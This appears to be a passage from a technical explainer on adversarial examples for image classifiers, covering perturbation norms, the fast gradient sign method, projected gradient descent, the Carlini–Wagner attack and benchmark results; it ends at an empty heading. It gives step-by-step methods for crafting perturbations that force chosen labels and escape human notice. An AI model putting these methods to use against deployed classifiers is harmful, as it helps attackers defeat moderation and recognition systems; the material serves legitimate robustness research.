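# Adversarial Examples in Image Classifiers: Additive Perturbations, Targeted Attacks and What Perturbation Size Measures

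## Adding a perturbation to an image to force a chosen label

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The most studied kind begins with an ordinary image. The attacker computes a small number to add to each pixel value, and these numbers together are called the perturbation. The attacker then submits the altered image to a classifier, which returns the label the attacker chose instead of the right one. The two images often look identical to a person. Researchers nearly always report the size of the perturbation, but they disagree about what that size measures.

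The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the earliest known adversarial attacks to 1988 and mentions attacks on linear spam filters from 2004. In 2013 two groups independently developed the method that most later work refines, which is to write the attacker's aim as a function of the input and use that function's gradient to find a better input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tried it on deep networks for images and gave adversarial examples their name. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, tried it on handwritten digits and on detectors of malicious PDF files. The set-up has changed little since. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, still add a bounded perturbation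 to the pixels, with limits of 1/255 to 8/255 on the change to any one value.

### From pixel values to a label

A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is an array of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

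A perturbation size means little unless the pixel scale is given. An 8-bit image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255, which puts them between 0 (darkest) and 1 (brightest) and makes the smallest step 1/255, or about 0.004. Both scales are still used, so the same limit on perturbation size may appear as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. Some networks rescale the pixels again. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked GoogLeNet, whose rescaling made the smallest step of an 8-bit image 0.007.

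*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes two further steps between the pixels and the label. The network first computes a score for each label, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier returns the label with the highest number. Suppose a network with three labels computes logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship". Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the classifier returns "cat".

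An attacker who wants "dog" can use the loss to guide changes to the image, because the loss changes gradually, while the label stays "cat" until it flips. The loss measures how badly the scores fit a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value for that label. In the example, it is 0.42 for "cat" and 1.42 for "dog". Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss for the correct label. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, either to raise the loss for the correct label or to lower the loss for the wanted one.

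The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which way to adjust them. It is an array of the same shape as the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that one pixel value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training, computes all 150,528 entries in a single backward pass through the network. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the entries of the gradient, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the small numbers that the attacker adds, then the loss changes by roughly

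g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Many small terms can add up to a large sum when the perturbation has the same sign as the gradient at each pixel.

### The smallest perturbation, and the best one within a budget

Szegedy and colleagues wrote r for the perturbation, where most later papers write δ, and posed the attacker's problem like this:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is the original image, a list of m pixel values, and f is the classifier. ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last condition keeps every value of the new image between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.

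The attack succeeds when f(x + r) = l, where l is a target label that the attacker chooses before the search begins. If the classifier returns any other label, even another incorrect one, the attack has failed. The goal is to find the closest image to x that the classifier labels l. If the classifier already labels x as l, the answer is r = 0. Several images may tie for closest, and finding even one exactly is hard in general. Szegedy and colleagues approximated the answer with a numerical optimiser, so the size of each perturbation they found is an upper bound on the true minimum.

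These formulas don't refer to what x + r depicts, so an attacker could satisfy f(x + r) = "ostrich" by painting an ostrich over the original picture, and the classifier would be right. Only the requirement that r be small rules this out. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state the assumption that a change that is small by the chosen measure doesn't alter the image's true class, so a new label must be a mistake.

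The other common form of the problem fixes the size in advance and asks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The correct label is y, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. A targeted attack instead minimises the loss for the target label t. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their training method on this form. During training, an attack repeatedly solves the inner problem against the network, and the network trains on the resulting images.

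The minimum-perturbation form measures how far each image is from the nearest image that the classifier labels wrongly. The budget form shows whether the attacker can succeed within a given distance, and how confident the classifier can become in the wrong label there. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, treats the two as different ways of settling one trade-off, in which greater confidence in the wrong label requires a larger perturbation.

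The smallest successful perturbation for each image gives more information than a test at a single budget. Suppose these perturbations have lengths 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.2 for five images. At a budget of 1.0, an ideal attack succeeds on three of them, so the robust accuracy (the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack) is 40%. At a budget of 0.5, it succeeds on one, so the robust accuracy is 80%. The same five distances give the accuracy at any other budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) cites this as an advantage of searching for the smallest perturbation. A test at 1.0 alone would not show whether attacks on the other two images would succeed at 1.1 or only at 10.

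An attacker may have good reason to prefer the budget form, which sets a limit on the size of the perturbation. The smallest successful perturbation moves the image just across the boundary between two labels, and Biggio and colleagues observed that a defender can undo this by shifting the decision threshold slightly. Their attack therefore pushed the image as far past the boundary as the limit allowed. In one demonstration, the attacker altered an image of a 3 so that a classifier trained to separate 3s from 7s would label it a 7. The total change in grey level, summed over all pixels, could not exceed 5,000 on a scale of 0 to 255 per pixel, which is about the same as turning twenty black pixels white. The classifier reliably labelled the attacked images as 7s, although they bore only a weak resemblance to that digit.

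### What the attacker wants and what he knows

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the label the attacker chose, f(x + δ) = t. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, f(x + δ) ≠ y. If there are a thousand possible labels, 999 of them meet this condition. Carlini and Wagner note that one way to run an untargeted attack is to run a targeted attack towards every wrong label and keep the result closest to the original image. The minimum perturbation for an untargeted attack is therefore never larger than for a targeted one, and results for targeted attacks also depend on the choice of targets. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target for each image and the hardest.

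Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send the model inputs and read its outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the outputs include the logits or confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker receives only the label. In a gray-box attack, which falls between the two, the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without access to the gradient can also train a substitute model, compute a perturbation on it, and hope that the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also works on the real model.

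Most tests of defences assume white-box access, even though it favours the attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on its design staying secret. They also reason that a model able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge will withstand one with less, though the converse does not hold. The degree of access affects how much computation and how many queries the attacker needs to find δ, but the size of a given δ is the same however it was found.

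### Four ways to measure a change

A norm is a rule for turning the whole array δ into one number. Four are in common use.

- L0 counts the entries that are not zero. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count as it was.)
- L1 adds up the absolute values of the entries.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the root of the sum of squares.
- L∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry.

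*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) describes how each norm favours a different kind of change. An attacker who must keep L0 low will change only a few values, but by any amount. L1 also favours localised changes but penalises their magnitude. L2 allows many small changes, and L∞ favours a faint change spread over the entire image.

Two alterations of a 224 by 224 colour image show how far the norms can disagree. The first moves every one of the 150,528 values by 8/255, up or down. The second turns a single black pixel white, which changes its red, green and blue values from 0 to 1 and touches nothing else. On the scale of 0 to 1 the sizes are:

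| Norm | Every value moved by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 150,528 | 3 |
| L1 | about 4,722 | 3 |
| L2 | about 12.2 | about 1.7 |
| L∞ | about 0.031 | 1 |

Which change is bigger depends on the norm. The first is seven times as large as the second in L2, but the second is about 32 times as large as the first in L∞. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker alter the whole image but not add the single white dot, while an L2 budget of 2 allows the dot but not the first change. Conventions also differ within a norm. For L0, Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels instead of altered values, which would change the 3 in the table to a 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, every figure in the last three rows is 255 times as large, and the first row stays the same.

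The additive threat model also restricts attacks mainly through its limit on ‖δ‖. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, contrast this model with attacks that apply one function to all pixels, for instance by turning every red pixel light red. But any altered image of the same dimensions, including a recoloured one, equals x plus some δ. The limit on ‖δ‖ rules out a strong recolouring because a uniform shift adds up over many pixels, even when a viewer would hardly notice it.

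### The experiments of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues reported the size of their perturbations using their own measure, distortion, which is the square root of the mean squared change in pixel values. It equals the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, so unlike the L2 norm, it does not grow merely because an image has more pixels.

The best-known result in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" concerns AlexNet, a deep network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The paper shows randomly chosen images that AlexNet labelled correctly, each beside a perturbed copy that it labelled "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this is an L2 norm of about 2.5, roughly the same as changing two black pixels to white. The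 paper also describes an attack on a car detector, built on a network with about a billion parameters, that stopped it from recognising the cars.

The MNIST experiments were smaller and allowed a closer comparison. The group measured the average distortion needed to bring each of six simple models to 0% accuracy on its own training images. Three of the models were linear, with no hidden layer, and differed in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. As a control, the group added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the same images. This noise was at least as large as the computed perturbations for every model but one.

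| Model | Error on unaltered images | Distortion for 0% accuracy | Error under random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 0.10 | 10.1% |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% |

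The two networks with two hidden layers misclassified every image when the computed perturbations had a distortion of about 0.06, but none under noise of 0.1. The linear models made about as many mistakes with this noise as without it. Under noise of 0.3, around five times the size of the computed perturbations, the two networks misclassified at most 5% of images. In another comparison, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

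In a second experiment, the group perturbed test images, so any unusual security on training images could not affect the results. Noise of 0.1 raised the error rates of three networks from about 2% to between 2.6% and 2.8%, while perturbations of about 0.06, computed for each network, caused errors on all the images. These were small networks without convolutional layers, and the paper has no matching noise test for AlexNet.

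So the direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size. The sum of gradient terms given earlier suggests why. Random noise agrees with the sign of the gradient at about half the pixels and opposes it at the rest, so that on average, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, its effects cancel. A computed perturbation takes the harmful sign nearly everywhere. (Why the harmful direction should need so little length is a harder question, and one with several competing explanations.)

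A perturbation computed to fool one network can also fool others, but the effect is weak when the perturbation is as small as possible. Szegedy and colleagues found that a 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of the images computed for a 200-unit network, while the 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of those computed for the 100-unit one. Networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST data misclassified between 5% and 8% of each other's adversarial images, compared with about 2.4% of images with random noise of the same size. Enlarging the adversarial perturbations raised the error rates.

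### What the size might measure

Each of these figures describes the size of a perturbation as an array of numbers. Researchers have given four reasons why that size matters.

The most common answer is that perturbation size approximates how noticeable a change is to a person. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the norm a proxy for perceptibility, and Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. An older answer, from research on spam and malware, is that size measures how much the attacker gives up by making the change. The spammer described by Biggio and colleagues, for example, can alter only so many words before his message loses its meaning. Carlini and colleagues defend a limit on size as a fixed test, because a stated norm and budget let an experiment refute a claim of robustness, however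 poorly the limit matches real threats. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues, however, that small perturbations are the wrong limit to study for security, because that limit corresponds to no specific threat that a deployed system faces.

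## How a targeted attack is computed and how large a perturbation it needs

An attacker can calculate the smallest perturbation for a linear classifier by hand. The same calculation helps explain most attacks on neural networks, which treat the network as linear for one small step, take the step, and repeat.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, the score for each label is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Suppose it labels an image "cat" and the attacker wants "dog". Let m be the gap between the two scores, and let w be the list of dog weights minus the list of cat weights. A perturbation δ raises the dog score relative to the cat score by

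w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

and the attacker needs this sum to reach m. (At exactly m the scores tie, and any slightly larger perturbation produces "dog".)

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

w·δ ≤ (norm of δ) × (dual norm of w)

The L1 and L∞ norms are duals of each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual. Since w·δ must reach m, the norm of δ must be at least m divided by the dual norm of w. For each of these three norms, some δ meets this bound exactly, so the bound is the size of the smallest perturbation.

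For example, an image might have four pixels, with w = (3, −1, 2, −2) and m = 0.8. L∞ measures only the largest change, so the attacker moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The absolute weights add up to 8, so each pixel must move by 0.8/8 = 0.1. Under L2, the best perturbation is proportional to w, whose Euclidean length is √18, or about 4.24, so the perturbation must have length 0.8/4.24, or about 0.189. L1 adds up the absolute changes at all pixels, so the attacker changes only the pixel with weight 3, where each unit of change has the most effect. That pixel must move by 0.8/3, or about 0.267.

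| Norm to minimise | Best δ | Its L∞ size | Its L2 size | Its L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| L2 | (0.133, −0.044, 0.089, −0.089) | 0.133 | 0.189 | 0.356 |
| L1 | (0.267, 0, 0, 0) | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

All three perturbations close the same gap of 0.8, and each is the smallest by its own norm and by no other.

The true minimum can be larger than the result of the division for two reasons. First, pixel values have a limited range. If the first pixel is already at 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1, which closes 0.3 of the gap. A pixel with a weight of 2 or −2 must then change by 0.25 to close the rest, which raises the L1 size from 0.267 to 0.35. Second, the perturbation that raises the score for "dog" to match "cat" may raise a third label, "fox", above both, so an attack that targets "dog" needs a larger perturbation.

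Goodfellow and colleagues tried the L∞ solution on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered images to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale of 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's weight.

### Putting a price on size

A neural network has no fixed w. The gradient of the score gap takes its place, but the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to search. The earliest method for deep networks handed the search to a general-purpose optimiser. Such an optimiser needs a function that changes gradually, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition that the classifier must return label l with a loss and solved

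minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where c is a positive constant that sets the price of size. If c is too high, the optimiser barely changes the image and the old label survives. If c is too low, the optimiser reaches the new label with a larger perturbation than necessary. The attacker runs the whole optimisation for one value of c after another and keeps the highest price at which the attack still succeeds. (The 2013 paper describes this as a search for the minimum c, which would suit a constant that multiplies the loss instead.)

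The optimiser was a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel value within its range. L-BFGS uses the last few gradients to estimate how the loss curves. The procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a neural network's loss has many valleys, so the result is an approximation. The procedure is also slow because each value of c requires a full run of the optimiser.

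### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a method cheap enough to use during training. They took the L∞ solution for a linear classifier and put the gradient of the loss where the weights had been:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss for the correct label)

The attacker changes each pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, and needs only one backward pass through the network. In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When each value was changed by 0.007 on the network's own pixel scale, GoogLeNet labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The method pushed the image away from "panda" without targeting "gibbon" or any other label.

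A targeted version needs the loss for the target label t, and a change of sign, because the attacker now wants to lower the loss:

δ = −ε × sign(gradient of the loss for t)

The untargeted method worked on a wide range of models. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it caused an error rate of 99.9% on a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, a kind of deep network then in common use. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong predictions was 97.6%.

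The targeted version is much weaker. Carlini and Wagner tested it on undefended networks, choosing a random target for each image and searching for any ε that would produce it. They succeeded for 42% of images on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 (a collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes) and only 2% on ImageNet. With the hardest target for each image, the success rate was 1% or less on all three. Following the gradient at the original image works well enough for changing the label from "panda", but poorly for reaching one particular label among a thousand, and a larger ε moves the image further from the point where the gradient was accurate.

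### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent fixes this by taking smaller steps and computing a new gradient after each. For a targeted attack with an L∞ budget, it works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target label at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α against the sign of its gradient.
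4. Project the perturbation back into the budget, by cutting any entry above ε to ε and raising any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip any pixel value below 0 or above 1, so that the result is still an image.
6. Return to step 2, until the classifier returns the target or the iterations run out.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the scale of 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 100 and always moves up reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. A pixel that starts at 250 stops at 255. If the sign of the gradient flips after three steps, the first pixel goes back from 106 to 104, a correction that the one-step method cannot make.

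Only the projection depends much on the norm. For L2, the attacker scales down the whole perturbation until its length equals the budget. For L1, the attacker reduces the magnitude of every entry by the same amount, and entries smaller than that amount become zero. For example, with an L1 budget of 0.6, changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Repeating this many times tends to leave large changes at a few pixels and none elsewhere.

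A search of this kind can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss when a different starting point might have led to a higher one. Mądry and colleagues started 100,000 untargeted runs from random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in clearly different places, but the final losses for a given image were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find maxima with a much higher loss. Their experiments can't rule out a rare, isolated maximum that none of the runs came near.

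Projected gradient descent works within a fixed budget ε, but an attacker may want the smallest perturbation that succeeds. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) used binary search to find the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds. They used this method to compare one-step and iterative untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. On an undefended network, the median L∞ size was 0.005 for the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and 0.002 for an iterative version much like projected gradient descent. On a network with adversarial training, the figures were 0.039 and 0.030. The one-step method overstated the size an attacker needs by a factor of two and a half on the first network and by about a third on the second.

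### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method in 2016 and tested each of its parts. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

where c now multiplies the loss f, so that a higher c puts more weight on reaching the target. The loss is a gap between logits:

f(x′) = max( highest logit of any other label − logit of the target, −κ )

In the earlier example with logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship", the loss for the target "dog" is 1.0 and falls to 0 when "dog" draws level with "cat". The constant κ is a confidence margin. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling at that point, and with a positive κ it keeps falling until the target leads every other label by κ. A margin makes the perturbation larger. In the four-pixel example, a margin of 0.4 would raise the gap to be closed from 0.8 to 1.2 and the L∞ size from 0.1 to 0.15. Carlini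 and Wagner measured perturbation sizes with κ = 0 and used larger margins to help perturbations transfer.

They chose the logit gap after comparing seven losses on MNIST. With random targets, attacks using the logit gap succeeded on every image, while attacks using the same gap between softmax values succeeded on only 44%. The mean L2 size of the perturbation was 3.47 with the logit gap and 4.35 with cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, which also succeeded on every image. Softmax values work poorly because the target's value is close to zero near the original image and hardly responds to small changes. For one loss, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single c could balance size against success along the whole path between them. The target's logit rises almost in a straight line along that path.

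The attack keeps pixel values in range by a change of variables. The optimiser adjusts a number v and sets the pixel to ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. A v of 0 gives mid-grey, and a v of 2 gives 0.98. With simple clipping, a pixel pushed far past its limit no longer responds to small adjustments and may never return to the valid range. In practice, the choice between the two methods made little difference with the best loss function.

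The four-pixel example shows the effect of c. At c = 0.05, the best trade-off narrows the gap only from 0.8 to 0.35, so the attack fails. At any c above about 0.089, it closes the gap exactly, with the L2 perturbation from the table. In a network, too high a c leads to larger perturbations, because the first optimisation steps move towards the target whatever the size of the perturbation. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, and values above 1 always succeeded but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest c that worked. In their comparison of losses, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps in each, so one perturbation could take up to 200,000 gradient computations, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method.

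The L∞ and L0 versions of the attack need extra steps. A penalty on the L∞ norm acts only on the largest entry, so the optimiser alternates between lowering one entry while raising another and doing the reverse. The attack instead penalises every entry above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time it succeeds. For L0, the attack finds an L2 perturbation, fixes the pixel that contributed least to it at its original value, and repeats with the remaining pixels until no perturbation of them produces the target class.

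Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, and the perturbations were so small that rounding could undo some of them. A further search that changed one pixel value at a time fixed every such case.

The attack also showed that failed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Defensive distillation trained a network so that its logits were about a hundred times larger. The softmax values then came so close to 0 and 1 that a computer rounded their gradients to zero. Earlier attacks relied on those gradients, and their success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the logits, succeeded on every image. The defence raised the mean L2 size for a random target only a little, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

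### Easy and hard targets

A targeted attack needs at least as large a perturbation as an untargeted one, since any perturbation that produces the attacker's chosen label also counts as an untargeted success. For a linear classifier with L2 distance, each wrong label has its own distance, which depends on the score gap and weight difference between it and the correct label. If those distances are 0.2 for "dog", 0.5 for "fox" and 0.9 for "ship", an untargeted attack needs a perturbation of size 0.2, and a targeted attack toward "ship" needs one of at least 0.9.

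In 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked undefended networks using 1,000 images from each of three datasets and recorded the mean perturbation size for the easiest wrong label, a random one and the hardest. On ImageNet they tried 100 random labels per image instead of all 999, so the true gap between the easiest and hardest labels is somewhat larger than they measured. Sizes are for pixel values from 0 to 1, and L0 is the number of altered pixels.

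| Images | Norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

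The attack reached its target on every image, even when the target was the hardest one. The gap in perturbation size between the hardest and easiest targets varies with the norm and the number of labels. In L2, the hardest target needed a perturbation about twice as large as the easiest on MNIST, three times as large on CIFAR-10 and seven times as large on ImageNet. In L0 on ImageNet, it needed one more than a hundred times as large. The CIFAR-10 figures for the easiest target are probably a little low, because the network already misclassified about a fifth of the images, and those needed no perturbation.

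L2 sizes are hard to compare across the three datasets because their images contain very different numbers of values. Distortion adjusts for this. For a random target, it is about 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 for MNIST, 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet. The L∞ sizes for ImageNet are similarly small, at about one step of an 8-bit image for the easiest target and two or three for the hardest.

The choice of target also matters to an attacker who would accept any wrong label, because a targeted search is often a better way to find an untargeted perturbation. Searching towards each of 999 labels takes too long, so AutoAttack, a standard benchmark suite, tries only the nine wrong labels with the highest logits. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this ranking uses the score gap but leaves out the norm of the weight difference, which the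 linear calculation also needs. Suppose one label trails by 1.0 and closes the gap at a rate of 2 per unit of change, while another trails by 2.0 and closes it at a rate of 8. The first is 0.5 away and the second is only 0.25 away, although its score is lower.

For each of the 100 highest-scoring wrong labels, MALT divides the score gap by the length of the corresponding gradient difference. It then runs a form of projected gradient descent towards the nine labels with the smallest ratios. In two of the published examples, MALT succeeded on an ImageNet photograph where AutoAttack failed, once with the label ranked 18th by logit and once with the label ranked 52nd.

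Such cases were rare. On nine adversarially trained models, MALT lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the strongest ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack. But MALT was about five times as fast on ImageNet and three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100, mainly because its better targets let Melamed and colleagues leave out AutoAttack's other attacks. Scoring all the labels instead of the top 100 didn't change robust accuracy on that ImageNet model.

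### What attacks of 2025 and 2026 have changed

Recent work has considerably reduced the computation an attack needs, but has reduced the size of the perturbation less. Much of the computation in a robustness test is spent on images on which the attack will never succeed. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) noticed that on such images, projected gradient descent with a fixed step often cycles through the same few points at the edge of the allowed perturbation range. Each step depends only on the current point, with no randomness after the start, so once the method returns to an earlier point, it must repeat the same loop. They stored a short fingerprint of each perturbation and stopped the attack at the first repeat.

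The resulting robust accuracy is identical by construction. For a large ImageNet model, the number of iterations over the test set fell from 29.4 million to 2.6 million. The largest reduction across twelve models was 96%, but on two CIFAR-100 models the loops seldom formed and the reduction was under 2%. On an undefended ImageNet network, with a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, successful attacks took a median of three steps, so at least half of the successful perturbations changed no value by more than 3/255.

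The most thorough recent comparison of perturbation sizes is in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), which combines several attacks that search directly for the smallest perturbation. It measures effort in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one. One of the attacks is a new version of projected gradient descent whose perturbation budget changes as it runs. The attack sets its first budget with the linear formula, which divides by the dual norm of the gradient. After each success it shrinks the budget towards the smallest perturbation found so far, and after each failure it expands the budget.

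With 12,000 queries per image, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models in L1, on 12 in L2 and on 10 in L∞. The score covers all budgets at once, and 100% means that no attack in the pool did better at any of them. Even a score near 100% doesn't prove that the perturbations are the smallest possible, because an attack outside the pool might find smaller ones. In L∞, AutoAttack already scored between 98.3% and 99.7%, which left little room for improvement. The largest improvement in L2 was on an ImageNet model, from 93.7% to 98.4%. These results don't revise the 2016 figures for hard targets, because all 13 models had defences and any wrong label counted as a success.

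Scionis and colleagues used a selection procedure to divide the 12,000 queries according to what reduced the perturbations most, which gives some idea of when a target helps. The procedure allocated 4,700 queries to targeted searches, which aim at a particular wrong label, in L2, 5,200 in L0, only 100 in L∞ and none in L1. With 4,000 queries in total, it allocated none to targeted searches under any norm. An attacker with few queries does better to push the image away from the correct label and accept whichever wrong label results.

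A third result is that an L1 attack often doesn't need to concentrate its change on a few pixels. In the four-pixel example, the L1 solution puts the entire change of 0.267 on one pixel. If no pixel may change by more than 0.15, the attacker can change two pixels by 0.15 and a third by 0.025, for a total of 0.325. This cuts the largest change by almost half and raises the L1 size by only about a fifth. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this on networks by running three L1 attacks with the usual budget and a cap on the change to any one value. In 18 combinations of attack, undefended model and image collection, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate, while the largest change in a typical perturbation fell by 80%.

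On one ImageNet network, capping the change to each colour value at 4/255 lowered an attack's success rate only from 89% to 85%. The L1 budget was 20, enough to turn 20 colour values from black to white. Using the whole budget under the cap requires changing at least 1,275 values. The attacker also has to apply the cap during the search. Cutting the single change of 0.267 down to 0.15 afterwards reduces the gap only from 0.8 to 0.35, so the image keeps its label. Shirian and colleagues found that attacks which applied the cap at every step had success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than attacks trimmed at the end. The tightest cap that an attack could tolerate ranged from 2/255 to 32/255 on the undefended models and varied more on adversarially trained models.

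## The view that size measures what a person would notice

On this view, perturbation size matters because it indicates how visible the tampering is, and many attacks have to get past people as well as software. A moderator may look at an uploaded picture, or an auditor may review an image after a classifier has made an odd decision. If they notice the tampering, they can remove the image, trace the sender or repair the classifier. Otherwise the attack may go on working for months, and the sender can say that the picture was ordinary and the software made a mistake.

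Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a person who wears a disguise at an airport. Staff who notice it can detain him, whatever the face-recognition system reports. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, likewise calls imperceptibility crucial for practical attacks that must go unnoticed. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the most relevant threat model is one in which the attacker may make any change that people cannot see.

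An attack may take thousands of steps, too many for people to judge the image at each one. A norm takes very little computation, and an optimiser can use it directly. The smallest perturbations also seem imperceptible by any standard, since a change well below one intensity level of an 8-bit image disappears when the attacker saves the file. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the early preference for L∞ to this limit on the precision of digital images. It calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary, because what a viewer notices also depends on how many pixels change.

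Few researchers checked whether pixel norms match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which were widely cited and measured attacks with pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed the match without evidence, half used norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

### Equal distances that look different

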